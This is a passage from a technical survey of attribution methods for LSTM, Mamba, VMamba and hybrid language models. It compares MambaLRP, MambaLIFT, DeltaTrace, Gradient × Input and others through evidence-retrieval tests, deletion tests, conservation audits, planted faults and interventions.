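The rows of $X_t$ are the inputs up to step $t$, and each row of $A_t$ is one set of weights. The last step connects directly to every earlier input, so the gradient no longer has to pass through all the memory updates. The overlap rose to between 0.103 and 0.124 at all three positions, with 100% accuracy. When only the last ten steps had this attention, the scores reached further back but still faded.

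They also used brain scans of people who performed a mental task and then rested. Models trained only on the rest period could not identify the task, so inputs from that period should receive little credit. But when they scored the inputs by an ordinary LSTM's gradients, more than 70% of the top-scoring tenth came from the rest period. Removing that tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%, while removing the tenth chosen with input-cell attention lowered it by 6%. This is good evidence that the LSTM used inputs that its gradients missed.

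A second remedy leaves the architecture alone and changes the training. In saliency-guided training, proposed by Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, the software computes the gradient for each training example and masks the inputs with the lowest values. It then penalizes the model if its prediction changes:

$$\mathcal L\big(f(X),y\big) + \lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(X)\,\|\,f(\tilde X)\big).$$

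Here $\mathcal L$ is the usual training loss, $\tilde X$ is the masked input, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the difference between the two predicted distributions. The model learns to give low gradients to inputs it does not need. For text, the method replaces each low-scoring word with the previous high-scoring one, which preserves sentence length. Training an image classifier this way doubled memory use and raised the time per pass through the data from 24 to 75 seconds.

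On three sets of sequences with early, middle and late blocks, an LSTM given guided training no longer favoured late inputs. The result was weaker on a broader benchmark of ten artificial datasets. The precision of the LSTM's gradient scores was 0.113 below that of random scores after normal training and 0.119 below after guided training, while their recall rose from 0.017 below random to 0.019 above. Combining guided training with input-cell attention worked better. Precision was then 0.118 above random, compared with 0.060 above random for input-cell attention with normal training.

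Like the LSTM redesigns described earlier, both remedies produce a new model instead of explaining an existing one, and the new model may rely on different inputs than the original does.

### Finding evidence in long prompts

Large language models allow a more realistic version of these tests, in which the designer hides a fact in a long prompt. "MambaLRP: Explaining Selective State Space Sequence Models" reports such a test on an instruction-tuned Mamba-2.8B. A pass code was placed among repeated filler sentences, at eleven depths and in prompts of three lengths. The test compared the position of the code with the positions of the tokens that MambaLRP scored highest.

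The top-scoring tokens accurately identified the code that the model retrieved. This is encouraging because the model can't guess a passcode, so it must have read it in the prompt, even from far back, to reproduce it. But the code is also the most unusual part of an otherwise repetitive text, so a method that merely highlighted unusual tokens could pass too. The measure uses only MambaLRP's scores, so it does not show whether Gradient × Input would also have found the code.

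Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with FlashTrace, a method that traces importance back through a long response in several rounds. They used the hybrid model Qwen3.5-9B and a harder set of retrieval tasks, in which the model must find several facts among distractors. In the needle tasks, the model must give the values of two, four or eight keys, or two, four or eight values of one key. In variable tracking, it must follow a chain of assignments, such as one variable taking the value of another. HotpotQA questions require it to combine facts from several passages.

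For the needle and variable-tracking tasks, the table shows the percentage of the annotated evidence that was among the highest-scoring tokens, counting only a fixed share of the input. For HotpotQA, it shows the percentage of questions for which the selected sentences contained every supporting fact.

| Task | Share of input selected | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 keys | 10% | 52.9 | 71.9 |
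| 4 keys | 10% | 38.6 | 54.2 |
| 8 keys | 10% | 10.7 | 14.6 |
| 2 values | 10% | 60.5 | 83.5 |
| 4 values | 10% | 46.2 | 61.4 |
| 8 values | 10% | 22.3 | 26.4 |
| Variable tracking, 2 steps | 10% | 67.8 | 94.2 |
| Variable tracking, 4 steps | 10% | 69.1 | 71.9 |
| Variable tracking, 6 steps | 20% | 83.1 | 97.4 |
| Variable tracking, 10 steps | 30% | 81.9 | 94.2 |
| HotpotQA | 30% | 58.3 | 95.8 |

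DeltaTrace recovers more evidence than the other method in every task. Each needle and variable-tracking row covers 100 prompts, but HotpotQA has only 48. The large gap on HotpotQA is therefore 46 questions against 28. Both methods find much less of the evidence when there are eight keys or values. This may be partly because more evidence has to fit into the same fixed 10% of the input.

Liang and colleagues did not test Gradient × Input or MambaLRP on Qwen3.5-9B, so these results can't show whether DeltaTrace improves on either method in a hybrid model. Their wider comparison used Qwen3-8B, a transformer without recurrent layers, and included the LRP variant AttnLRP. DeltaTrace's advantage over AttnLRP varied greatly with the task. In variable tracking, DeltaTrace recovered 88% of the evidence on average and AttnLRP recovered 79%. In the two-key needle task, the figures were 67% and 21%.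 On HotpotQA, AttnLRP was slightly ahead, with 87.5% against 85.4%.

The annotations also give the correct attribution only if the model gets its answer from the marked text. That is a safe assumption for the needle tasks, because their keys and values are specific to each prompt. HotpotQA's questions are about real people, places and works, so a model may have learned some of the answers in training. If it answers from that knowledge, a low score for the supporting passage is correct, but the test counts it as an error.

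## Deletion tests on trained models

A deletion test checks attribution scores by deleting inputs and measuring how the output changes. If a method gives the word "disgusting" the highest score for a negative label, deleting that word should lower the model's output for that label more than deleting "lunch". The test doesn't require knowing the correct attribution in advance, so researchers can run it on ordinary text and any trained model. Much of the evidence that one attribution method beats another in recurrent and state-space models comes from such tests.

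### Two orders of deletion

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues run the test in four steps:

1. Score every input for the class that the model predicts.
2. Delete the inputs in stages, highest scores first, and record the logit of that class after each stage until nothing is left.
3. Start again with the full input and delete in the opposite order, lowest scores first.
4. Subtract the area under the first curve from the area under the second.

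As a formula,

$$\Delta A = A_{\text{lowest first}} - A_{\text{highest first}} .$$

With a good ranking, the logit falls early in the first run and late in the second, so $\Delta A$ is large and positive. With a random ranking, $\Delta A$ is about zero. Reversing a ranking swaps the two curves and flips the sign of $\Delta A$, so a clearly negative result means the method tends to rank the inputs in the wrong order.

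The deletion test can be done by hand on the two-token example from the earlier sections, where the full output is 1.787. Setting only token 1 to zero lowers the output to 0.731, setting only token 2 to zero raises it to 1.964, and setting both to zero gives 0. The area under the deletion curve is 0.812 when token 1 is deleted first and 1.429 when token 2 is deleted first, so a method that ranks token 1 above token 2 gets $\Delta A = 0.617$. The LRP variant that halves relevance at every product ranks token 2 first and gets $\Delta A = -0.617$.

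Gradient × Input, signal-take-all LRP and both reference-based methods get 0.617, although their scores for token 2 range from 0.155 to 0.731 and deleting that token raises the output. The test uses only the order of the scores, so it can't detect errors in size or sign that leave the order unchanged. $\Delta A$ also has the same units as the logit, so a higher value for one model may only mean that its logits are larger.

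Some papers also report an insertion test, which starts from a blank input and restores the highest-scored parts first. This produces the same partly deleted inputs as deleting the lowest-scored parts first, but in reverse order, so the two tests give nearly the same result. In the first version of their paper, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues reported 1.978 for deletion and 2.038 for insertion on the same film-review model.

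Which output to measure matters more. Ali and colleagues, who derived Mamba's implicit attention matrix, recorded an image classifier's accuracy during deletion instead of the logit of the correct class. Accuracy changes only when another class overtakes the correct one, so it doesn't reflect a deletion that halves a large lead. The logit does, but it can also fall when all the logits fall by the same amount, which leaves the model's confidence unchanged.

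### Word removal in LSTMs

Arras and colleagues introduced signal-take-all LRP in 2017 and compared it with the squared gradient, which measures how strongly a word affects the score for a class but not whether it supports or opposes that class. They tested both on an LSTM that sorted film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive, and reported better results for LRP. In the test set, the squared gradient's ten highest-scored words for "very positive" include "broken-down" and "lackadaisical", and its ten lowest are mostly function words such as "into" and "that". LRP's ten highest include "funnier" and "charm", and its ten lowest include "wrong" and "forgettable".

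In their 2019 chapter, Arras and colleagues used the same LSTM to compare attribution methods, including Gradient × Input. In each of the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words, they scored every word for the true class and removed up to five words. They removed the highest-scored words first from sentences the model had classified correctly, expecting accuracy to fall, and the lowest-scored words first from sentences it had misclassified, expecting accuracy to rise.

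For correctly classified sentences, accuracy fell fastest with signal-take-all LRP, occlusion and contextual decomposition, which did about equally well. Gradient × Input came next, followed by the squared gradient. The half, proportional and absolute rules for LRP were almost no better than removing words at random. For misclassified sentences, occlusion did best, ahead of signal-take-all, contextual decomposition and Gradient × Input. The other LRP rules were again close to random. The squared gradient was worse than random because the words it scores lowest tend to be unimportant, rather than words that count against the true class.

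Occlusion has an advantage here because it scores words by almost the same operation as the test. But both occlusion and contextual decomposition did badly on the subtraction task, where the correct attribution is known. Success in a deletion test therefore doesn't guarantee success on such a task, even for the same kind of network.

### Mamba language models

In the largest published comparison for Mamba, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues fine-tuned models with 130 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters on four text datasets. The models classify film reviews (SST-2), short biographies by medical occupation (Medical BIOS), pairs of sentences by whether the first implies or contradicts the second (SNLI), and tweets by emotion (Emotion). They predict a class instead of the next token, so the results apply only indirectly to text generation. The table gives $\Delta A$ for the largest model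 and for the image classifier Vim-S, a version of Vision Mamba.

| | SST-2 | Medical BIOS | SNLI | Emotion | Images (Vim-S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.007 | −0.037 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.001 |
| Gradient × Input | −0.043 | −1.434 | 0.083 | −1.533 | −0.018 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.675 | −1.908 | −0.747 | −4.228 | 0.209 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.322 | 1.937 | 0.331 | 4.314 | 1.217 |
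| Attention rollout | 0.452 | 2.241 | 0.292 | 0.530 | 2.427 |
| MambaAttr | 0.341 | 5.326 | 0.343 | 3.849 | 2.676 |
| LRP, normalization rule only | 0.820 | 5.305 | 0.731 | 5.094 | 2.548 |
| MambaLRP | 1.157 | 7.083 | 0.899 | 5.637 | 4.715 |

MambaLRP has the highest score in every column, and it also leads on all four text datasets with the two smaller models. Its lead over the next-best method on text ranges from 4% to 47%. The smallest leads are over the simpler LRP baseline on the Emotion dataset. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these averages, so the narrowest leads could be due to chance. However, chance is unlikely to explain why MambaLRP ranks first in all 12 combinations of text dataset and model size.

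Gradient × Input is close to random or worse in every column. It did much better in the LSTM test, where the network had a single recurrent layer and no normalization layers. Normalization may explain much of the difference. Each Mamba block normalizes its input at every position, so making one token's embedding 1% larger barely changes the first block's normalized input. Gradient × Input measures how the output responds to this scaling, so in a model with a single block, every token except the last would score almost zero, however much the model relied on it.

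With more blocks, the scaling does have an effect, because the skip connection carries the enlarged embedding past the first block and gives it more weight relative to what that block added. Gradient × Input then measures how the output responds to this change. The response can be negative even for a token that supports the prediction.

The LRP baseline in the table supports this explanation. It treats the size of the vector in each normalization layer as a constant but uses none of MambaLRP's three repairs for the Mamba block. This change alone raises the result from −0.043 to 0.820 on film reviews and from −1.533 to 5.094 on tweets. A large part of Gradient × Input's failure in these models therefore comes from the normalization layers, which transformers also have, and the rest comes from the recurrent memory and its gates.

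SmoothGrad's results depend strangely on model size. With the 130-million-parameter model, they are positive on all four text datasets, including 1.377 on film reviews, where only MambaLRP does better. With both larger models, they are negative on all four. The result of −4.228 on tweets is far from random, since reversing the ranking would give 4.228, almost as high as Integrated Gradients. The averaged gradients thus contain information about which words matter, but with the wrong sign.

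One possible cause is the noise that SmoothGrad adds. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report one setting, a standard deviation of 0.15 with 30 samples. If the larger models have embeddings with smaller entries, the same noise would distort them more. Scaling the noise to the magnitude of the embeddings could test this conjecture.

The comparison may also have put Integrated Gradients at a disadvantage. It used 30 points on the path, far fewer than the method's inventors needed for an LSTM. With a zero reference, so few evenly spaced points would hardly sample the part of the path where a normalized embedding changes most. The method's scores are therefore a lower bound on what it can achieve with more computation and a better reference.

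The two methods based on implicit attention do moderately well. MambaAttr, which weights the attention matrices by gradients for the chosen class, beats plain rollout in 11 of the 12 text comparisons. The gap is widest for tweets, where MambaAttr scores 3.849 and rollout scores 0.530 with the largest model. This is plausible, since rollout gives a word the same score no matter which of the six emotions one wants to explain.

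### Which of MambaLRP's rules matter

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also removed or replaced MambaLRP's rules one at a time, using the image classifier and the smallest language model on film reviews. The table lists the variants in order of their effect, along with the simpler LRP baseline.

| Variant | SST-2, Mamba-130M | Images, Vim-S |
|---|---|---|
| Full MambaLRP | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Without the SiLU rule | 1.943 | 4.618 |
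| Without the output gate rule | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Gate branch held constant instead of the half rule | 1.577 | 3.592 |
| Without the scan rule | 0.577 | 0.144 |
| Normalization rule only | 0.877 | 2.548 |

The scan rule, which holds the memory coefficients constant, has by far the largest effect. The SiLU rule makes almost no difference, although plain Gradient × Input gives some values the wrong sign at this activation function. Those values are small, so they probably have little influence on the ranking.

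Without the scan rule, the method still corrects the activation function and the output gate, but it scores below the baseline that has none of the three repairs, on both text and images. Apparently the errors of plain gradients partly offset each other, so the fall from 1.978 to 0.577 does not measure how much the scan rule adds by itself. Partially adapting the method to another recurrent layer could also do worse than not adapting it at all.

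Conserving relevance at the output gate does not always improve the deletion score. The ordinary gradient doubles the relevance that passes through the gate and scores 1.721. Holding the gate branch constant conserves the total but scores only 1.577, while the half rule also conserves it and scores 1.978. Of the three, only the constant-gate variant gives tokens no credit for their effect on the gate, so that credit seems to improve the ranking.

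Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not test the opposite choice, holding the scan's output constant and sending all relevance through the gate branch. They argue that this would discard the long-range information the scan carries.

### Why the half rule works in Mamba and fails in LSTMs

In the LSTM test, the half rule ranked words hardly better than chance, while in Mamba it beat the alternatives at the output gate. The two experiments apply the rule in different places. The LSTM version halves relevance at every gate, including the forget gate, which stored content passes through once per word. MambaLRP halves it only at the output gate, which content passes through once per block, and gives the content all of the relevance inside the scan. Both sets of results therefore support giving all of the relevance to the content in the memory update.

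Repeated halving is the most likely cause of the failure in LSTMs, but this is a conjecture because the LSTM comparison changed the rule at all gates at once. Arras and colleagues used a bidirectional LSTM. If the classifier uses the last output of each direction, a word in the middle of a 20-word sentence is about ten forget gates away from either output, and almost none of the relevance along the cell state would reach it. High scores would cluster at the two ends of the sentence, regardless of where the important words were. The proportional and absolute rules, which also give the forget gate a share at every word, failed too.

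The shape of the gates may also contribute, since relevance can become inflated in an LSTM's sigmoid gates but not in the SiLU of Mamba's gate branch. Using the half rule only at the LSTM's output gate and signal-take-all at its other gates would help separate the two explanations. If the forget gates are the cause, this mixture should rank words about as well as signal-take-all at every gate.

### Image models and the choice of replacement

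In the Vim-S test, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues delete pixels by setting them to zero, in steps of 10%, after normalizing the images. The results depend strongly on the setup. The first version of their paper gives 1.878 for MambaLRP and 0.792 for MambaAttr, while the final version gives 4.715 and 2.676. MambaLRP does better in both versions, but its advantage shrinks from a factor of 2.4 to 1.8.

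Kakati and Puhan tested different replacements for deleted pixels. They chose the settings for MambaLIFT and MambaLRP using 1,000 calibration images and the smaller of two VMamba classifiers, then compared the methods on 1,000 other images with those settings fixed. In the main test, they replaced each deleted pixel with the mean colour of the training images.

| | Smaller VMamba | Larger VMamba |
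|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.010 | 0.013 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.117 | −0.060 |
| Integrated Gradients, mean-colour reference | 0.420 | 0.488 |
| LRP, normalization rule only | 0.944 | 0.878 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.359 | 1.068 |
| Integrated Gradients, four noise references | 2.539 | 2.684 |
| MambaLRP | 3.876 | 3.716 |
| MambaLIFT | 4.160 | 3.810 |

MambaLIFT's lead over MambaLRP is statistically significant in both models, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.35 in the smaller model and 0.03 to 0.16 in the larger one. When Kakati and Puhan instead replaced deleted pixels with a blurred version of the image, the intervals were 0.00 to 0.12 and −0.03 to 0.09, respectively. By the criteria they set in advance, MambaLIFT was then no worse than MambaLRP in the smaller model and equivalent to it in the larger one.

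MambaLIFT's lead also depends on its own reference. The results above average its scores over four random-noise images. With a mean-colour reference instead, it reached at most 3.83 on the calibration images, while MambaLRP reached 3.85. The rule for convolution layers had a much larger effect than the choice of method. Giving extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the output raised MambaLRP from 1.89 to 3.85, and MambaLIFT with noise references from 2.79 to 4.10. In Vim-S, a similar rule in the convolution layers had raised MambaLRP only from 4.684 to 4.715.

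With a mean-colour reference, Integrated Gradients gets only 0.420 in the smaller model, compared with 2.539 with the noise references, even though the mean-colour reference exactly matches the replacement used in the main test. A matching reference therefore doesn't guarantee a good result, possibly because pixels already close to the mean colour differ little from the reference and so get scores near zero even if the model relies on them.

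These experiments give good reason to prefer MambaLRP or MambaLIFT to Gradient × Input in VMamba, but little reason to prefer either of those two over the other. MambaLIFT also still outperforms Integrated Gradients with noise references after the change to blurred pixels, by about one logit unit or more in both models. These results do not establish the same ranking for text, which has no exact counterpart to a mean colour or a blur.

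### A hybrid language model

Liang and colleagues also compared DeltaTrace with FlashTrace in deletion tests on the hybrid model Qwen3.5-9B. They replaced the highest-scored prompt tokens with an end-of-sequence token in 20 steps and recomputed the log-probability of the same response.

Two measures summarize the resulting curve, and lower values are better for both. RISE is the area under the curve after rescaling it to 1 for the full prompt and 0 for the fully masked one. A steady fall from 1 to 0 would give 0.5. MAS also compares the fall with the attribution scores, so it depends on their size as well as their order. For example, MAS adds a penalty if the deleted tokens account for 90% of the positive attribution but the response has lost only half of its rescaled score.

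| Task | RISE: FlashTrace | RISE: DeltaTrace | MAS: FlashTrace | MAS: DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 keys | 0.098 | 0.100 | 0.255 | 0.131 |
| 4 keys | 0.141 | 0.158 | 0.265 | 0.224 |
| 8 keys | 0.370 | 0.403 | 0.439 | 0.589 |
| 2 values | 0.097 | 0.080 | 0.247 | 0.108 |
| 4 values | 0.128 | 0.113 | 0.254 | 0.151 |
| 8 values | 0.251 | 0.221 | 0.326 | 0.299 |
| Variable tracking, 2 steps | 0.151 | 0.110 | 0.222 | 0.130 |
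| Variable tracking, 4 steps | 0.116 | 0.101 | 0.189 | 0.134 |
| Variable tracking, 6 steps | 0.130 | 0.115 | 0.205 | 0.150 |
| Variable tracking, 10 steps | 0.154 | 0.156 | 0.231 | 0.204 |
| HotpotQA | 0.215 | 0.147 | 0.313 | 0.237 |
| MoreHopQA | 0.209 | 0.143 | 0.289 | 0.200 |
| MATH | 0.378 | 0.264 | 0.484 | 0.337 |

DeltaTrace has the better RISE score on 9 of the 13 tasks and the better MAS score on 12. Its largest RISE gain is on MATH, a set of mathematics problems.

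On the three tasks with several keys, FlashTrace has the better RISE, even though DeltaTrace found more of the annotated evidence. This may be partly because the researchers used three rounds of FlashTrace's tracing for the evidence test and only one for deletion. The tests also measure different things. Finding the evidence means covering whole sentences that contain a key and its value, whereas RISE improves most when a method ranks first the few tokens whose deletion does the most damage, such as the digits of the value.

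A similar conflict appears in the transformer Qwen3-8B. On HotpotQA, AttnLRP was slightly ahead in finding the supporting sentences, but its RISE score was the worst of the seven methods Liang and colleagues compared (0.155, against 0.028 for DeltaTrace). The choice of method therefore depends on whether a user wants to find the sentences to check or the tokens the response depends on most.

The deletion test closely matches DeltaTrace's definition because DeltaTrace uses the end-of-sequence token as its reference, so its scores add up to the total change that the test measures between the full and the fully masked prompt. This is reasonable if the user wants to explain that change. However, the test doesn't show whether DeltaTrace would keep its lead if deleted tokens were replaced by something else. As in the evidence tests, the comparison on Qwen3.5-9B omits Gradient × Input and MambaLRP.

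### Unnatural inputs

The main objection to deletion tests is that they measure the model on inputs unlike any it saw in training. A review with half its words missing may get a low logit because it no longer resembles a review, regardless of which words were deleted. Arras and colleagues acknowledge that their shortened sentences may be ungrammatical.

Comparing two orders of deletion removes part of the problem. Both runs use the same replacement and delete equal amounts at each stage, so a general loss from damaged inputs lowers both curves and largely cancels in $\Delta A$. RISE uses only one order, so this loss does not cancel. Even with two orders, the cancellation is incomplete when they damage the input differently. For example, removing a few scattered pixels creates sharp speckles, while removing a compact region leaves the rest of the image intact.

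Recurrent memory further complicates deletion tests because a replacement token also affects the gates. When a token's embedding is set to zero in Mamba, the layer still performs an update and its memory still decays, because the step size depends on a learned bias as well as on the token. Removing the token from the sequence avoids this extra update but makes its neighbours adjacent in the short convolution.

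A special token could have a larger effect. In training data, an end-of-sequence token often separates unrelated documents, so a recurrent layer might learn to clear its memory there. Suppose a filler word keeps 99% of a stored value of 4, and the end-of-sequence token that replaces it keeps only 10%. The replacement lowers the stored value from 3.96 to 0.40, so the test would make the filler word look important even though it contributed nothing to that value. It is not known whether Qwen3.5-9B responds to the token this way, but replacing unimportant words with several different tokens would help to find out.

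Arras and colleagues got similar results for their LSTM whether they cut words out of the sentence or set their embeddings to zero. The corresponding check is missing for Mamba. The MambaLRP paper specifies zeros as the replacement for images but does not state one for text, so a reader can't tell how much the language results depend on the replacement.

Redundant inputs make the deletion curve harder to interpret, even when every shortened text is natural. If a review contains both "awful" and "terrible", deleting either one may leave the prediction unchanged. A method that scores both words highly then gets no credit until both are deleted. This delay comes from the model and is not a fault in the scores.

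The objection matters most for small differences between methods. Changing the replacement removed most of MambaLIFT's lead over MambaLRP, and could also remove a lead of 4% on one text dataset. The objection explains Gradient × Input's results in Mamba and VMamba less convincingly. Those results are close to random or worse across several datasets, model sizes and kinds of input, so an artefact of the replacement would have to affect this method consistently but not the others.

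### Time and memory

The methods that do well in these tests differ greatly in the time and memory they need. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured the time per explanation for Mamba-130M on an A100 data-centre GPU. Kakati and Puhan measured time and peak memory for VMamba on a consumer graphics card with 8 GB. The two sets of times are not comparable because the models and hardware differ. The VMamba columns refer to the smaller model.

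| | Mamba-130M: seconds | VMamba: seconds | VMamba: GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 0.034 | 0.027 | 0.15 |
| MambaLRP | 0.031 | 0.056 | 0.20 |
| SmoothGrad, 30 samples | 0.979 | 0.205 | 1.21 |
| Integrated Gradients, 30 points | 0.974 | 0.191 | 1.18 |
| MambaLIFT, one reference | – | 2.17 | 0.54 |
| MambaLIFT, four references in turn | – | 8.66 | 0.54 |
| MambaLIFT, four references together | – | 3.17 | 2.26 |

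In the language model, MambaLRP is slightly faster than Gradient × Input, probably because the backward pass can skip derivatives of terms held constant. Methods that need 30 passes take about 30 times as long. In VMamba, they take only about seven times as long but need eight times the memory, which suggests that the software runs many of the passes in parallel.

MambaLIFT with four references takes 57 to 155 times as long as MambaLRP, depending on whether it processes the references together. Kakati and Puhan attribute this mainly to double-precision arithmetic and a separate backward pass for each reference, so a more efficient implementation could reduce the difference. Despite the extra time, MambaLIFT does only slightly better than MambaLRP in one version of the deletion test and almost no better in the other.

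The Mamba times in the table use fast GPU code for the scan. Without it, Gradient × Input takes 0.76 seconds and MambaLRP 0.43, while attention rollout takes 2.2 seconds and MambaAttr 2.7. The paper gives no times for attention rollout or MambaAttr with the fast code. That code is designed to avoid storing the intermediate states from which these two methods build their attention matrices, so they may not be able to use it.

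Liang and colleagues report DeltaTrace's running time only for the transformer Qwen3-8B. Over 16 examples, DeltaTrace took 11.4 seconds in total and used at most 18.8 GB of memory, compared with 12.2 seconds and 21.5 GB for one round of FlashTrace. DeltaTrace runs the model forward twice and backward once, and recomputes intermediate values one layer at a time to save memory. Its extra storage grows linearly with text length for both attention and Gated DeltaNet layers. Computation in attention layers grows with the square of the length, so in a hybrid model those layers would account for most of the computation needed to explain very long prompts.

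## Audits and interventions inside the model

A poor result in a deletion test can come from the attribution rules, a bug in the code, or the replacement for the deleted inputs, and the test cannot show which. Researchers therefore also examine the calculation and the model directly. In an audit, they compare attribution scores with a quantity that is known exactly, such as the output the scores should add up to. In an intervention, they replace part of the model, such as a layer's memory coefficients, and compare the change in output with the score the method gave that part.

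### Measured conservation errors

The simplest audit is to add up the scores for one input and compare the total with the output. In the Mamba-130M plots by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, the Gradient × Input totals were far from the output, while the MambaLRP totals were much closer.

The table gives the median errors, as a share of the target, that Kakati and Puhan measured for these two methods and MambaLIFT in VMamba image classifiers. It also gives $R^2$, which compares the squared errors with those from guessing the average target for every image. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative value means guessing the average would have been closer.

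| | Smaller VMamba: median error | $R^2$ | Larger VMamba: median error | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 0.82 | −91.8 | 0.86 | −326.7 |
| MambaLRP | 0.31 | −32.8 | 0.19 | −38.6 |
| MambaLIFT | 0.00000012 | 1.000 | 0.00000018 | 1.000 |

In the smaller model, MambaLRP's squared errors are about 34 times those of the constant guess. Its totals are therefore poor estimates of the logit, even though the median gap is only 31%.

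MambaLIFT's error of about one in ten million in the table comes from rounding. Kakati and Puhan compute its scores in double precision, and the worst relative error at 138 checkpoints inside the smaller model was below two parts in $10^{15}$. The larger error in the table matches the difference between their double-precision copy and the released single-precision model.

These errors are not a fair basis for ranking the methods, because the methods have different targets. Gradient × Input and MambaLRP explain the logit itself, while MambaLIFT explains the difference from the logit for a reference input. For a model that computes $2x+3$, with $x=1$ and a reference of 0, Gradient × Input gives $x$ a score of 2, which is 60% below the output of 5. A difference method also gives $x$ a score of 2, but its target is $5-3=2$, so its error is zero. The difference in error comes entirely from the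 bias.

Conservation errors are more useful for comparing versions of one method on one model. Even there, a smaller error doesn't guarantee a better ranking of the inputs, as the tests of rules for Mamba's output gate showed.

### Different maps with the same total

The earlier comparison of MambaLIFT's rules showed that scores can change while their total stays fixed. The table gives those results in more detail for the smaller VMamba and adds the effect of each reference. The first column gives the rank correlation between the new and original maps of pixel scores. The second gives the overlap between the top-scoring tenth of pixels in each map, calculated as the number of pixels in both tenths divided by the number in either.

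| Change | Rank correlation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| **Splitting the three-factor product that writes to memory** | | |
| In two stages (three versions) | 0.995–0.997 | 0.92–0.94 |
| Step size first, then write coefficient, then content | 0.825 | 0.61 |
| Content first, then write coefficient, then step size | 0.849 | 0.63 |
| **Carrying relevance back through memory** | | |
| With the actual retention factors only | 0.937 | 0.74 |
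| With the reference retention factors only | 0.542 | 0.42 |
| **Replacing the mean-colour reference** | | |
| Black image | 0.109 | 0.28 |
| White image | 0.216 | 0.32 |
| Slightly blurred image | 0.111 | 0.13 |
| Strongly blurred image | 0.298 | 0.21 |
| One noise image | 0.264 | 0.20 |
| Average over four noise images | 0.386 | 0.25 |

In every row, the scores sum to the target. Part of the effect of blurring arises because a slightly blurred picture still looks like the original. The logit difference averages only 5.3, compared with 8.9 for a mean-colour reference, so the scores explain a smaller change.

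That does not explain the black image. Its average logit difference is 8.93, almost the same as the 8.94 for mean colour, but the two maps have a correlation of only 0.11. One reason is that any input equal to the reference gets a score of zero, so black parts of an object get no credit when the reference is black.

Computing a language model's attribution scores against two references, such as zeros and mask tokens, takes little extra compute and shows how much the scores depend on the choice of reference.

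Another experiment limited how many scan steps back memory could carry relevance from an output to an earlier position. The resulting map's correlation with the full version was 0.934 with a limit of 16 steps, 0.984 with 64, and 0.998 with 256. When memory carried no relevance, the scores added up to 71% of the target. With a limit of four steps, the total fell to 62%, because some of the relevance that arrives through memory is negative.

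### Planted faults

Correct rules can still have faulty code. The wrong SiLU slope mentioned earlier was one of four faults that Kakati and Puhan planted in MambaLIFT:

- They swapped directions in which the model scans the image.
- They left out two of the routes from the scan's input to its output.
- They ran the scan's backward pass in single precision.
- They used a wrong slope for SiLU wherever its input was the same in the actual and reference runs.

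Their checks detected all four. To see why the wrong slope left conservation intact, suppose a SiLU unit adds two inputs, and one rises by 1 while the other falls by 1. The sum stays at 0, where the slope of SiLU is 0.5, so the inputs should score +0.5 and −0.5. A faulty slope of 5 would give them +5 and −5. Both pairs add up to zero, which is the correct total because the unit's output did not change.

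The gradient comparison that exposed this fault uses a reference very close to the actual input. The slopes between the two runs then approach ordinary derivatives, so the backward pass must match the gradient that standard software computes. The check requires switching off the convolution rule that favours contributions with the same sign as the output, because that rule is designed to differ from the gradient.

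### Replacing one mechanism at a time

MambaLIFT divides relevance among the mechanisms of each block as well as among pixels. "Selection" covers the step size and the write and read coefficients, "content" is the value written to memory, and "memory" is what the scan carries from one step to the next. To test these shares, Kakati and Puhan set one mechanism in one block to its value from the reference run and left the other computations alone. They compared the resulting fall in the logit with the relevance MambaLIFT assigned to that mechanism. For memory, they recomputed the scan so that each update started from the reference run's previous state.

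The table gives the rank correlations between relevance and the fall in the logit, for three kinds of reference.

| Mechanism | Noise | Mean colour | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content written to memory | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Selection, all three coefficients | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| Step size alone | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Write coefficient alone | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Read coefficient alone | −0.16 | −0.22 | −0.04 |
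| Memory | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| Whole scan branch | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

Relevance gives some information about the effect of replacing content, but almost none about the effect of replacing selection or memory. On 250 images, memory was also cut in every scan of every block at once. With noise references, MambaLIFT had assigned memory 30% of the logit difference, but cutting it raised the logit by an amount equal to 29% of that difference. Relevance therefore predicted the wrong sign, although images with more memory relevance tended to have larger falls in the logit (a correlation of 0.44).

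The two-token example shows how a correct calculation can disagree with an intervention. The memory after the first token was 3.928, against 0 in the reference run, and the second token's retention factor was 0.269, against 0.5. The symmetric rule and the intervention treat these two changes differently:

| | Relevance | Fall in output when set to its reference value |
|---|---|---|
| Old memory | 1.510 | 1.056 |
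| Retention factor | −0.454 | −0.908 |
| Both together | 1.056 | 1.056 |

Each factor's relevance includes half of the joint effect of −0.908, but each intervention reverses all of it, so the falls from the separate interventions add up to only 0.148. In VMamba, the effect of replacing the whole scan branch differed from the sum of the effects of the separate replacements by 0.54 to 0.93 logit units. Later blocks also respond nonlinearly to each replacement, which can change the order and sign of the effects.

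Relevance and the fall in the logit agree again when the changes are very small, because a joint effect is a product of two changes. If both changes become a thousand times smaller, their separate effects shrink about a thousandfold and the joint effect a millionfold. Curvature in later layers becomes negligible for the same reason. When Kakati and Puhan used a reference very close to the input, relevance and the fall in the logit agreed to within 0.14%. The low correlations in the table therefore come from the size of the changes, not from a bug.

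They are also consistent with MambaLIFT's good deletion results. A pixel's score is the sum of its relevance through all mechanisms, so the ranking of pixels can be good even if the way relevance is divided among mechanisms predicts little.

### Controls for interventions

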